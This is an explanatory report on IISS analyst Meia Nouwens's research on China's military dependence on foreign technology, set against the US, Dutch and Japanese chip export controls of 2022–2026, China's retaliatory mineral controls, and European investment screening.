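# Meia Nouwens on US–China technology competition, export controls and semiconductors

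## Who is Meia Nouwens, and what are the chip controls she is writing about?

Meia Nouwens studies how China equips its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. She works at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute best known for *The Military Balance*, its yearly survey of the world's militaries. Some of the PLA's equipment depends on foreign technology, so her work extends to the technology rivalry between the United States and China. The main US tool in that rivalry is the export control, a rule that forbids companies to sell certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires them to get a licence first. Since 2022 the most contested export controls have covered advanced chips, the high-performance semiconductors that companies use to train and run AI models.

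She has written much less about chips than about engines, state-owned arms companies, universities and foreign investors, so readers mostly have to infer her view of chip controls from her view of restrictions in general.

### Career and main texts

Nouwens is Senior Fellow for Chinese Security and Defence Policy at IISS, where she leads the China Programme and research on China and Taiwan, according to APLN's *Meia Nouwens*, a biography from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists. She also hosts the institute's podcast, *Sounds Strategic*, including an episode that followed the May 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, the IISS defence summit in Singapore. According to the Lowy Institute's *Meia Nouwens*, she was previously Research Fellow for Chinese Defence Policy and Military Modernisation, and jointly led a China Security Project with the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in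 Berlin.

Before IISS, she worked for the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps, as a policy officer at the EU's office in Taipei and a trade analyst at its delegation in Wellington, New Zealand. *Meia Nouwens*, a note from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists these posts along with a master's degree in modern Chinese studies from Oxford and Peking University and a working knowledge of Mandarin.

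Nouwens studies China's defence industrial base, meaning the companies and institutes that develop and make its military equipment. This is the part of her research that bears on export controls, because it deals largely with foreign technology coming into China. She also studies the Digital Silk Road, under which Chinese companies build telecoms networks and other digital infrastructure abroad. She leads the IISS work on it, according to *Meia Nouwens*, a speaker's biography from the Estonian defence institute ICDS.

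Meia Nouwens is a different person from Veerle Nouwens, who also writes on Asian security and works for IISS. Veerle Nouwens came from the Royal United Services Institute, another London defence institute, and is now Executive Director of IISS–Asia in Singapore, as Fulcrum's *Veerle Nouwens* states. The two are easy to confuse because both have been guests on the same podcast episodes, including CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue*, and the US commission that heard Meia Nouwens in January 2023 published a biography of Veerle Nouwens that June.

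The main texts, in date order:

- 2018: Nouwens and Helena Legarda of MERICS wrote a report on China's pursuit of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), as part of the two institutes' joint work on Chinese security.
- February 2021: with Lucie Béraud-Sudreau she published "Weighing Giants" in the journal *Defence and Peace Economics*, an attempt to measure the growth of China's big arms companies.
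- 23 February 2021: the House of Commons Defence Committee, for *China's Military Ambitions* (2021), questioned her alongside Charles Parton of the Royal United Services Institute and Alessio Patalano of King's College London.
- 18 May 2022: the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, for *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), called her as a witness in an inquiry whose subtitle was "from aspiration to reality".
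- 7 June 2022: the House of Commons Defence Committee, for *UK Defence and the Indo-Pacific* (2022), opened a new inquiry with a session on the threat from China, and she was one of three witnesses.
- 26 January 2023: Nouwens (2023), in *China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities, Panel III*, gave written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, on how China acquires foreign technology.

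The 2023 testimony is the fullest statement on technology among them, and its terms recur throughout her work. Technology transfer is the movement of technology or know-how to another country. Nouwens insists that much of it is lawful, as when companies buy foreign firms, researchers collaborate or students go abroad. Investment screening is a government's review of investment on security grounds, whether inbound (from foreign investors) or outbound (from domestic investors to places like China). Military-civil fusion is the policy, much promoted under Xi Jinping, of joining China's civilian and military economies so that the PLA gains from commercial innovation. She is fairly sceptical of that policy. She reports that private companies still struggle to break into an arms industry dominated by the state, and that early Chinese accounts of the policy's success are mixed. She estimated that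 by 2022 the seven state-owned groups that make non-nuclear equipment all ranked in the world's top 20 by defence revenue.

Searches turn up very little from Nouwens on chips since January 2023. Summaries of the *Sounds Strategic* episodes from 2023 to 2026 mention European rearmament, Ukraine, the US–China tariff war and quantum technology, but not semiconductors or export controls. Searches for her name together with Nvidia (the American company that dominates AI chips), DeepSeek (a Chinese AI developer) or decoupling produce no statement of hers. She had a natural occasion to discuss chips in February 2025, weeks after a DeepSeek model had sent American chip shares tumbling, in a half-hour interview for Voice for CHOICE's *China's Military Modernization with Meia Nouwens* (2025). The summary lists defence spending, new technological capabilities and lessons from Ukraine. She may well have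 commented somewhere, since a summary leaves out most of a conversation and general searches miss a good deal of what IISS publishes on its own website. But it would be wrong to attribute a position on Nvidia's sales to her without a quotation.

### Why AI needs these chips, and where the supply can be blocked

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) or similar AI chip does thousands. The largest models need many thousands of these chips working together, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one runs. Running a finished model takes the same hardware. A developer with weaker chips can compensate by linking more of them,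 but this takes more money and electricity. Chip controls therefore tend to make computing more expensive and scarcer for China without cutting it off.

The chips come out of a long international supply chain, and a government can try to block it at several points.

The United States is strongest in chip design. Nvidia and its rival AMD design the leading AI chips, and American companies also dominate the software that engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. The government can block access at this stage simply by forbidding the sale of the finished chips or the software.

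The tools for making chips are harder to replace. Fortune (2025) notes that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns onto silicon. American firms hold comparable positions in less well-known steps, such as depositing thin layers of material, etching them away and checking the result. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the American position as central to US policy, because nearly every Chinese chip factory contains American equipment. The 2022 US rules singled out 11 types of advanced tool that had no foreign substitute.

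Fabrication, the manufacture of the chips, is even more concentrated. In August 2025, Fortune described Taiwan's TSMC as the only company able to make the newest generation of advanced chips. Its factories use American tools and software, and US law claims authority over certain foreign goods made with them. Washington can therefore stop a Chinese designer from having its best AI chips made in Taiwan.

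An AI chip also needs fast memory, because it spends much of its time fetching a model's weights, and the processor sits idle if the memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and mounting them right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of it in 2024. A Chinese company that made a decent processor would still need this memory to compete.

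Most of these choke points involve companies outside the United States, so the controls work only while allied governments cooperate. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the industry, told Fortune that the controls rest on "a complex multinational coalition" that all parties will hesitate to disrupt.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

US officials have been tightening chip controls since 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, their stated aims are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to limit the computing and AI applications that depend on them. The policy changed decisively in 2022. That August, as China held large military exercises around Taiwan, officials privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100. A former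 official told The Wire China, for *Walling Off China* (2025), that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, though the exercises made them more urgent. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the goal was now "as large of a lead as possible".

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published the rules that turned this into policy. They restricted sales to China of AI chips, chip-design software, advanced manufacturing equipment, and the parts and support that keep such equipment running. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. ISDP (2023), a Stockholm institute, overstates this requirement as a blanket ban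 on US citizens taking part in projects with Chinese entities. Even so, the scope of the rules was startling for China, which spent $415 billion on imported chips that year, more than it spent on crude oil. Arcesati and Hmaidi, two analysts at MERICS, called the rules the most sweeping restrictions on technology flows to China since the Cold War and thought they might produce two separate semiconductor industries. That would be a form of decoupling, which means deliberately cutting trade, investment and research ties between two economies, in whole or in chosen sectors.

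BIS's October rules banned an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia got around the ban by slowing the links on its A100, leaving the processor as fast as before, and selling the result in China as the A800. Allen (2025) regards the rules as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy, but counts such sales among the reasons they did not achieve all their goals.

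Nouwens submitted her written testimony to the US commission on 26 January 2023, three months after the rules came out. In it she does not discuss the rules by name, writing only that the US has "deepened and expanded its export controls", and her chip figures rest on research from before October 2022. Her spoken answers are in a separate transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities* (2023). The omission from the written text is not very strange, since the commission had asked her about China's methods of acquiring technology in general. Still, her account of dependence on foreign chips describes China before the controls had had time to work. Her main texts were written before any of the later measures, so nobody can fairly quote them for or against those measures.

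Within days of her testimony, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking tools as well. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch ones followed in September. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines were already off limits to China, so the new Dutch rules covered some older lithography machines, which a skilled factory can still use to make fairly advanced chips. An analyst whom GZERO Media (2023) interviewed that February saw the deal as part of an effort to widen the technological gap between China and the US as much as possible.

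In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test, closing the gap that had allowed the A800. Nvidia responded with another reduced chip, the H20. It has done this often enough that the Congressional Research Service lists the modified chips in a separate table. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and two dozen more types of manufacturing tool. The next month, days before Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, describes the rule as the culmination of the Biden-era measures, with worldwide restrictions on advanced chips, an accompanying licensing scheme, and new controls on the weights of some AI models.

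US policy on chip controls became hard to predict under President Trump. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and in May it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In July, Nvidia said that the government would allow H20 sales again. Major US chip companies then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales, reportedly as part of the price of their licences, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). In December, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, recalls that at the start of that year one could imagine the controls either tightening or loosening dramatically.

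BIS wrote the new approach into its licensing policy in January 2026, attaching conditions to the licences while the government put a tariff on the chips. Willkie reads the combination as a change of strategy, in which the United States would try to stay ahead in total computing capacity while letting its companies keep growing their business in China. It is uncertain how far those terms still held in December 2026. Officials had changed course on AI chips for China four times between April 2025 and January 2026, so the details are worth checking against the current regulation.

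## Where does China's military still depend on foreign technology, and how does China respond when access is closed?

By January 2023, China's arms industry could supply the PLA with nearly every kind of modern equipment. Nouwens (2023) says in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that it still needed certain parts, machines, know-how and trained people from abroad, but that this list was getting shorter.

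China's military still depends on foreign engines. Aircraft and naval engines made up the largest share of Chinese purchases between 2015 and 2020 in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) database of international arms transfers. Together with engines for armoured vehicles, they accounted for almost half of China's recorded weapons imports. Russia, Ukraine, France and the UK all sold China engines. Jet engines are hard to copy, even with one to examine, because much of the difficulty lies in the alloys and the manufacturing process.

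SIPRI's database leaves out most smaller components, for which the United States and its allies are far more important suppliers. Nouwens names precision measuring tools, chips and chipmaking machines. She says China also depends on foreign education and intellectual property. About a million Chinese students were abroad, a third of them in the US, and some 120,000 were in American science and engineering programmes in 2020–21, four times as many as in 2005. She judges China's own technical workforce too small and not good enough for the country's needs. RAND's *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base*, which summarises a study Congress required, reaches the same conclusion.

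Some items on her list, though, reflect import reliance across Chinese manufacturing as a whole, not specifically what the PLA lacks. The personal vehicles, blood products and surgical supplies she includes under "specialist machinery" come from the RAND study, where they illustrate the biggest areas of that reliance.

### What her two figures measure

Her chip figure has the same problem. She writes that China can produce only 15.3% of the semiconductors it needs, citing Grimes and Du's *China's emerging role in the global semiconductor value chain* (2022). The number is probably older than their article, because EDACafe (2019) reports the same 15.3% for 2018, using data from the market research firm IC Insights. Factories in China made $23.8 billion worth of integrated circuits that year, and the Chinese market was worth $155 billion. That market includes the chips for every phone, car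 and washing machine that China assembles, so the percentage doesn't measure how much the military depends on foreign chips. A country could import 85% of its chips and still make all the ones its missiles need, or make most of its chips and still have to import the ones for its missiles.

The figure also counts foreign-owned factories in China, including those of TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Intel. Without them, the Chinese share is much smaller. Design & Reuse's *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans?* cites an IC Insights estimate that companies headquartered in China supplied 4.2% of the market in 2018.

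The closest equivalent for 2025 is about 18.4%. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which continues the IC Insights series, forecast production of $33.6 billion in a market of $183.0 billion. The share has grown slowly, by three percentage points in seven years, and IC Insights had expected it to pass 20% by 2023.

Other estimates for 2024 vary. Goldman Sachs, cited by The Korea Times (2026), estimated that domestic suppliers met about 14% of Chinese demand by value and would meet around 37% by 2030. Chinese companies would then have more than tripled their share from 4.2% in 2018, provided the two firms count in the same way, which they may not. TrendForce (2026) cites a much higher figure, 33%, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The estimates probably differ because analysts can define a Chinese chip by the factory's location, the owner's nationality or who designed it.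 All of them are far below the 70% that Beijing had wanted by 2025, so Nouwens's general point about the civilian economy has held up.

Her other figure, that almost 20% of imports by companies in China's defence industrial base came from the US, relates more directly to the military. It comes from *Open Arms* (Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne, 2019), written for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates security questions through public records. *Open Arms* started from 51 known participants in military supply chains, including the 11 largest state-owned arms groups, and added their direct shareholders and subsidiaries to reach 1,665 entities. A commercial trade database recorded 65,727 shipments to these entities in China between April 2014 and April 2019, of which 13,043 (19.84%) came from the United States. Japan and Germany were next, and eight of the top ten countries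 of origin were US allies.

This is a count of shipments, so a box of gaskets counts the same as a machine tool. It also covers everything the companies import. China's state shipbuilding group, which received a quarter of the shipments, builds merchant ships as well as warships. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues found that 61% of the shipments fell into product categories that include export-controlled goods, but the categories are very broad, and the largest was taps and valves.

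Few chips appear in this data. Only one of the five largest controlled categories covered integrated circuits, with 1,135 shipments, less than 2% of the total, and their leading origin was Malaysia. Chips can also arrive inside other equipment or through a distributor, but C4ADS offers decent evidence that the US and its allies supply China's arms companies and little evidence that they supply chips for weapons. Its best example of military chip technology involves power semiconductors, a different kind of chip from those in the AI controls. In 2008, a Chinese train manufacturer bought control of Dynex, a British maker of power semiconductors, and the technology reportedly ended up in an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft from carriers.

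### Did she contradict herself?

In June 2022 Nouwens told the House of Commons Defence Committee that China's arms makers "no longer really rely on foreign technologies". Seven months later she wrote that these companies still depended on foreign innovation, education and components for some of their research and manufacturing. Quoting only one of these statements can make her sound either relaxed or worried about China's access to Western technology.

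The two statements are mostly consistent if the first is about finished weapons and the second is about what goes into them. China designs and builds its own fighters, warships and missiles, so it rarely needs to import a complete system, but it may still buy an engine, a measuring instrument or a chip. Nouwens makes both points in her 2023 testimony and in the June session. A few minutes after her June remark about foreign technologies, she listed what China would still like from Russia but Russia had refused to sell: its most advanced fighters, certain engine technologies and its best air defence systems. She added that China did not necessarily need them to complete its modernisation.

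The distinction doesn't cover everything, because "foreign technologies" would ordinarily include engines and chips. She also made the claim in an answer about defence spending, and went on in the same sentence to compare China's present capacity with the previous three decades. She was probably describing a trend and put it too strongly. The written version, in which China needs foreign intellectual property only for "a few remaining technologies, such as engines", is more careful and better to quote.

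An embargo on complete weapons would do little to a country that builds its own. Export controls on components and machine tools can still hurt, but most of these are commercial goods with many civilian buyers, so they are harder to police and costlier to ban.

### Two tracks

At the same June 2022 session, an MP asked whether Chinese technology would one day overtake the West's. Nouwens replied that China wanted to end its dependence, but that "for the next five years", until mid-2027, she expected "a dual-track approach". The government would fund innovation at home while China kept getting from abroad whatever was easier to get there than to develop.

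The second track has saved the PLA a lot of time. Engineers developed many of its air force and rocket force platforms by reverse engineering, which means taking apart a foreign product to learn how to make it. China got much of the original equipment legally, through arms imports or licensing agreements. Nouwens divides the current routes into legal and illegal ones.

The unlawful methods are mainly espionage and theft. She cites a CSIS survey of 160 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the US between 2000 and 2021. Almost half involved hacking. Just over half targeted commercial technology, and about a third targeted military technology. Three quarters of the cases dated from 2010 or later, although she notes that this could reflect better reporting as well as more spying. Some transfers are hard to classify as lawful or unlawful. In a 2021 survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce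 in China, 16% of respondents said they had felt compelled to transfer technology while operating there.

China's lawful routes to foreign technology include takeovers, joint research, study abroad, investment in start-ups and over 200 state programmes that recruit foreign-based experts. These programmes drew nearly 60,000 professionals to China between 2008 and 2016. Chinese investors have put at least $4 billion into American venture capital firms since 2010.

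Nouwens doubts that stolen designs are always worth much. In her written testimony, she cites the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who argue that copying gets harder as weapons become more complex, because so much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of the people who built them. She made the same point at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing. If the argument is right, it makes sense for China to seek out people with that knowledge. When a commissioner asked which acquisitions worried her outside the usual list of AI and quantum computing, she named advanced computing and said "acqui-hires", in which a company buys a start-up mainly to get its staff, were the thing to watch. Her example was the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which had bought a German data-analysis firm for its engineers.

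In her opening statement that day, Nouwens also came the closest she has to judging the chip controls. She said that after the US restricted exports of advanced chips and specialist machinery, Beijing directed money to domestic substitutes, but "results so far are limited". The October 2022 rules were less than four months old at the time.

China has kept funding its chip industry. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and chips are a priority in its five-year plan for 2026–30. Financial News (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese capital spending on semiconductors to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than the bank had forecast a year earlier.

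China's efforts to make its own chips have progressed since 2023, but unevenly. In *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, Van Gerven (2026) puts the domestic share of chipmaking equipment at 35% in 2025, up ten points in a year. He also mentions reports that chipmakers must now buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers to get approval for a factory expansion. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones in 2023. Smaller numbers refer to more advanced manufacturing generations, and TSMC has reached 2 nanometres. Goldman Sachs puts the yield on SMIC's advanced production at only 23% in 2026, meaning more than three in four chips are faulty, and doesn't expect it to reach 50% until 2030.

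According to TrendForce, 13 Chinese industry executives have proposed that the country reach 80% self-sufficiency in chips by 2030, and build and test 7-nanometre production lines that use only Chinese equipment. On that schedule, China would still be testing how to make a 7-nanometre chip without foreign tools seven years after SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes access to advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as severely constrained. Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore told DW that people often exaggerate China's progress.

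The domestic track looks much as Nouwens described it. On the foreign track, she didn't predict that Chinese companies' access to chips would come to depend on Beijing as well as Washington. In her account, China takes the foreign product whenever that is easier, and only foreign governments put up obstacles. But when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing has signalled it could let some companies buy another Nvidia chip, one for high-end professional computers, because AI developers are so short of computing power.

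This is probably because easy imports undercut the domestic track. Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, and customers prefer Nvidia. Beijing seems to accept some shortage to give its own producers a market, then loosens the rules when the shortage starts to hurt. The policy is still dual-track, but the government deliberately gives up some convenient purchases.

### When one route closes

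Nouwens also told the commission that as the US and its allies respond, China's methods of acquisition will change "in nature, technological focus and geography". For example, she said, Western countries cut off China's arms industry after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, and it turned to Russia. When the US tightened its screening of Chinese investment, investors looked to Europe, and when European governments grew warier of big takeovers, they bought smaller stakes in start-ups. As Chinese student numbers fell in the US, they rose in countries like the UK. She expected the Indo-Pacific to become a greater focus next, and said Chinese companies were already funding start-ups and research centres in the Gulf. She noted that hardly anyone had studied technology transfer in these regions.

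The 1989 case is strong, but the investment case is weaker than Nouwens suggests. By her own account, Chinese investment in Europe peaked in 2016 and then declined, but the US didn't greatly tighten its investment screening until it passed a law in 2018. If US restrictions had been diverting large sums to Europe, the European total should have risen after that. Beijing also began restricting capital outflows in late 2016, which would explain a fall in both the US and Europe. Her point about the shift to smaller deals doesn't depend on this and seems sound.

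Displacement also requires an alternative elsewhere. A Chinese investor who can't buy an American robotics start-up can try one in Germany or Singapore, but a chipmaker that can't buy ASML's most advanced machine has no second supplier. Her argument therefore implies that, smuggling aside, restrictions at the narrowest choke points in the chip supply chain will lead to little movement abroad and more effort at home.

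AI computing turned out to be easier to obtain elsewhere, because a company can use a chip without owning it. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best products rented them in foreign data centres, often in Southeast Asia. This fits Nouwens's forecast well, since both the method and the country changed. However, she never mentioned rented computing, and the customers were commercial AI developers, most of them with no known connection to the arms industry.

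In November 2026 that route also began to close. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Later that month, news came that the US government was tightening its own rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese users (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Nvidia AI Chip Restrictions Expand as US Closes Cloud Computing Loophole*). Around the same time, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China altogether despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

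By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were planning to spend less on Nvidia hardware and computing services in 2027 and more on Chinese substitutes, according to four people cited in a Reuters report that Slashdot quotes in *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). These plans illustrate both of Nouwens's claims, that companies use foreign workarounds while they are available and turn to Chinese suppliers when they run out. Closing the last loophole will probably help Huawei and other Chinese chip designers find customers, whatever else it achieves.

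### China's own export controls

Nouwens focuses on how China adapts when it can't buy foreign technology. The largest gap in her account is that she says almost nothing about China's ability to retaliate by restricting what it sells.

At the January 2023 hearing, April Herlevi of the Center for Naval Analyses, the other witness on the panel, said that Beijing felt unfairly burdened by US measures, most recently the chip controls, and was "putting in place mechanisms to respond". The chair then asked Nouwens whether she had anything to add, and she described how China licenses its arms exports, which can take about ten steps. Her answer fit the question, which had been about arms sales, but she didn't discuss retaliation there or in her written testimony.

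Six months later China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in infrared optics. In December 2024, one day after the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 during a trade truce. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China does over 90% of the world's rare earth processing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so few buyers could turn elsewhere.

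The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) concludes that these restrictions threatened American production of cars, medical devices, spacecraft and many critical defence products. It adds that the need to avoid further escalation limited Washington's options.

The RAND study Nouwens cited for China's weaknesses already contained evidence of its leverage over minerals, though it would be unfair to expect her to have predicted gallium licences. Of 37 minerals with defence uses, RAND found 18 concentrated in China and 14 in countries with close ties to it. Only five were concentrated in the United States, Australia and Canada. Beijing can also grant licences to one country and refuse them to another, which gives US allies a reason to hesitate before joining the next round of controls.

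## What does she think Europe and the UK should do?

Nouwens wants European governments to screen Chinese investment more strictly, agree on which areas of research are off limits, and pay for more of their own innovation. Outside the sensitive areas, she wants them to keep trading and doing research with China. She has held this position with little change since December 2018, nearly four years before the American chip controls.

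### The 2018 report with Helena Legarda

Nouwens and Legarda (2018), in *Emerging technology dominance*, argue that the EU had no coordinated way to promote or protect its own dual-use technology. Each member state had its own policy, and only 12 of the 28 screened foreign investment. China, by contrast, gave the state, industry and universities shared goals, such as raising Chinese industrial robots' share of the home market to half by 2020 and 70% by 2025. It backed such targets with subsidies, cheap loans and protection from foreign competitors.

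The 2018 report probably draws too sharp a contrast between China and Europe. In it, Nouwens and Legarda wrote that all of China's major industries and technology companies had been quick to embrace military-civil fusion. Nouwens later grew more sceptical. In June 2022 she told the House of Commons Defence Committee that some of the innovation hubs China had built for it were completely empty. Europe could still gain from better coordination, but it may not have been as far behind as the report implies.

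In two of the report's examples, Europe contributed to China's progress in space. In 2003 China became a partner in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and put €200 million into it. The EU shut China out in 2007, but by then Chinese engineers had seen technical information, some of it with military uses. They reportedly used it in Beidou, China's rival system. Tighter rules on sharing information might have prevented that.

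No such rule would have kept the quantum satellite project in Europe. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first proposed the satellite to the European Space Agency, which was so slow that it never reached a decision. He then took the idea to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where his former PhD student Pan Jianwei led the Chinese team. China launched the world's first quantum satellite in August 2016. Europe lost the project through slow funding, so the case supports spending more on research rather than stricter protection.

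Export controls had gaps too. German marine diesel engines, designed for civilian use and built in China under licence, reportedly power some of the PLA's submarines. EU rules did cover dual-use goods, but national governments interpreted them as they saw fit. They reported to Brussels only the licences they refused, so nobody there knew how much they had approved. (Nouwens and Legarda make a slip in this passage. They say the EU's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports predates the Maastricht Treaty, which dates from 1992. They may have been thinking of the 1989 declaration behind the EU's arms embargo on China.)

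Their recommendations fall under protection and promotion. To protect its technology, the EU should have a stronger screening mechanism. If member states can't all agree on one, a smaller group should coordinate their national rules, let others join later, and perhaps offer EU research money as an incentive. Governments should tighten export controls together with the US, Australia and New Zealand, after agreeing on what "dual-use" means. They should also improve cyber defences and restrict research cooperation with China only in specific sensitive sectors.

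Nouwens and Legarda say the EU should promote technology by assessing what its economies and armed forces will need, then creating a dedicated fund for dual-use research, because existing EU funds were too slow and too general. They also want more technical education and an exchange scheme between research centres, modelled on the Erasmus programme for students.

They warn against copying either China or the United States, and deny that Europe is in a technological race. They recommend a list of areas where cooperation with China is forbidden, but where security isn't at stake, they want Europeans to work with China on climate change, ageing and space exploration. Space exploration is an odd choice, since their own chapter on space describes the technology as intrinsically dual-use and Galileo is their main cautionary example.

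### The European evidence in her 2023 testimony

Nouwens brought newer European evidence to the US commission in January 2023, mostly about investment and universities.

Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, alarmed European governments in 2016 when it took over Kuka, a German maker of industrial robots. They worried that a strategic industry had come under foreign ownership. Nouwens gives no evidence that Kuka's technology reached the PLA. Germany tightened its rules after the takeover, and in August 2018 it stopped a Chinese company from buying Leifeld, whose machines make high-grade metal parts for aerospace.

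She takes her figures for the later move into start-ups from the research firm Rhodium. Chinese venture capital in Europe reached €1.2 billion in 2021, more than double the year before, and most of it went to Britain and Germany. But the main targets included e-commerce, financial technology and gaming as well as AI and robotics, so only part of the money could plausibly matter to the PLA.

Her evidence on universities has a more direct military connection. Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative journalism platform, examined 2,994 papers that Western European researchers had written since 2000 with colleagues at institutes directly linked to the PLA. China's National University of Defence Technology accounted for 2,210 of them, or 74%. The subjects included computer science, new materials, photonics and AI.

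A count of papers doesn't measure what the PLA learned. Anyone can read a published paper, and the Chinese co-authors probably gain more from training and unpublished know-how. Denmark's Aalborg University is a clearer case of collaboration helping the PLA. Its researchers reportedly helped a Chinese naval university develop electrical components for ships and submarines without realising whom they were working with. Nouwens also notes that joint papers dipped in 2019 and attributes this to Covid-19, which can't be right because the pandemic didn't reach Europe until 2020.

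### Why EU screening stayed a patchwork

In 2019 the EU adopted a regulation that encouraged member states to screen foreign investment but didn't require it. The European Commission could review a worrying deal and give advice, which the national government was free to ignore. Nouwens and Legarda had already called this feature of the draft "deeply problematic".

Nouwens described the result as a patchwork. A Chinese investor could avoid screening by choosing a country that had none, a sector that a country's rules left out, or a stake too small to trigger a review. When she testified, a few member states still had no screening mechanism and no plans for one.

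The EU has since fixed part of this. A revised regulation, in force since 16 July 2026, requires every member state to screen foreign investment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) adds that governments must also check EU-based buyers ultimately controlled by someone outside the EU. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* notes that screening must cover a minimum list of sectors, which includes AI and semiconductors. Member states have 18 months to comply, so the patchwork could last until early 2028.

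The obligation to screen changes little in itself, because 26 of the 27 member states already had a regime and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The minimum list matters more, because it leaves investors fewer unprotected sectors to choose from. But governments still make the final decision, and A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain, in *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*. The EU has therefore done about half of what Nouwens and Legarda wanted. It may go further, since the Commission has also proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act with EU-level review of some large investments.

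The main problem may be a lack of political will, though, rather than weak rules. Grzegorz Stec of MERICS told British MPs in May 2026, at a hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026), that many EU countries had screening laws but lacked the will to use them against China. Nouwens and Legarda did say that success would depend on political will, but their only proposal for creating it was to offer research money.

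Screening also does nothing about companies that already have Chinese owners, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and other products. Wingtech, a Chinese company, had bought Nexperia years earlier. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power over Nexperia's decisions. Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told the Business and Trade Committee that the Dutch have accused Wingtech of transferring technology out of Nexperia's Manchester site. The Netherlands had been restricting exports of chipmaking tools since 2023, but those controls did not help in a dispute over ownership.

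### Six recommendations to Congress

Nouwens ended her 2023 testimony with advice to American lawmakers, much of which concerns their allies:

1. Congress should support a public investigation of technology transfer across all sectors, including through investment in start-ups.
2. The US should coordinate its measures with allies and with other partners, because Chinese investment shifts towards them when America closes a door.
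3. Governments should counter China's talent-recruitment programmes, and the US should share what it has learned with foreign universities.
4. Academic collaboration with China should continue, with a clear definition of the strategic areas that are closed to it.
5. Where Chinese money is unwelcome, governments should help universities and start-ups find other funding.
6. The US should help partners beyond Europe set up investment screening, and work with allies, the EU in particular, on screening outbound investment.

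None of these is an export control, on chips or anything else. She had asked Europe for stricter export controls in 2018, so their absence doesn't mean she opposes them. But her list does show that she thought more work was needed mostly on investment, people and research.

Her fourth recommendation concerns academic openness, which she argues is no less important because China exploits it. She also argues that researchers often don't know they are helping the PLA. If she is right, a short, clear list of closed subjects would prevent much of the harm while leaving most research open. It would do less to stop researchers who knowingly help for money.

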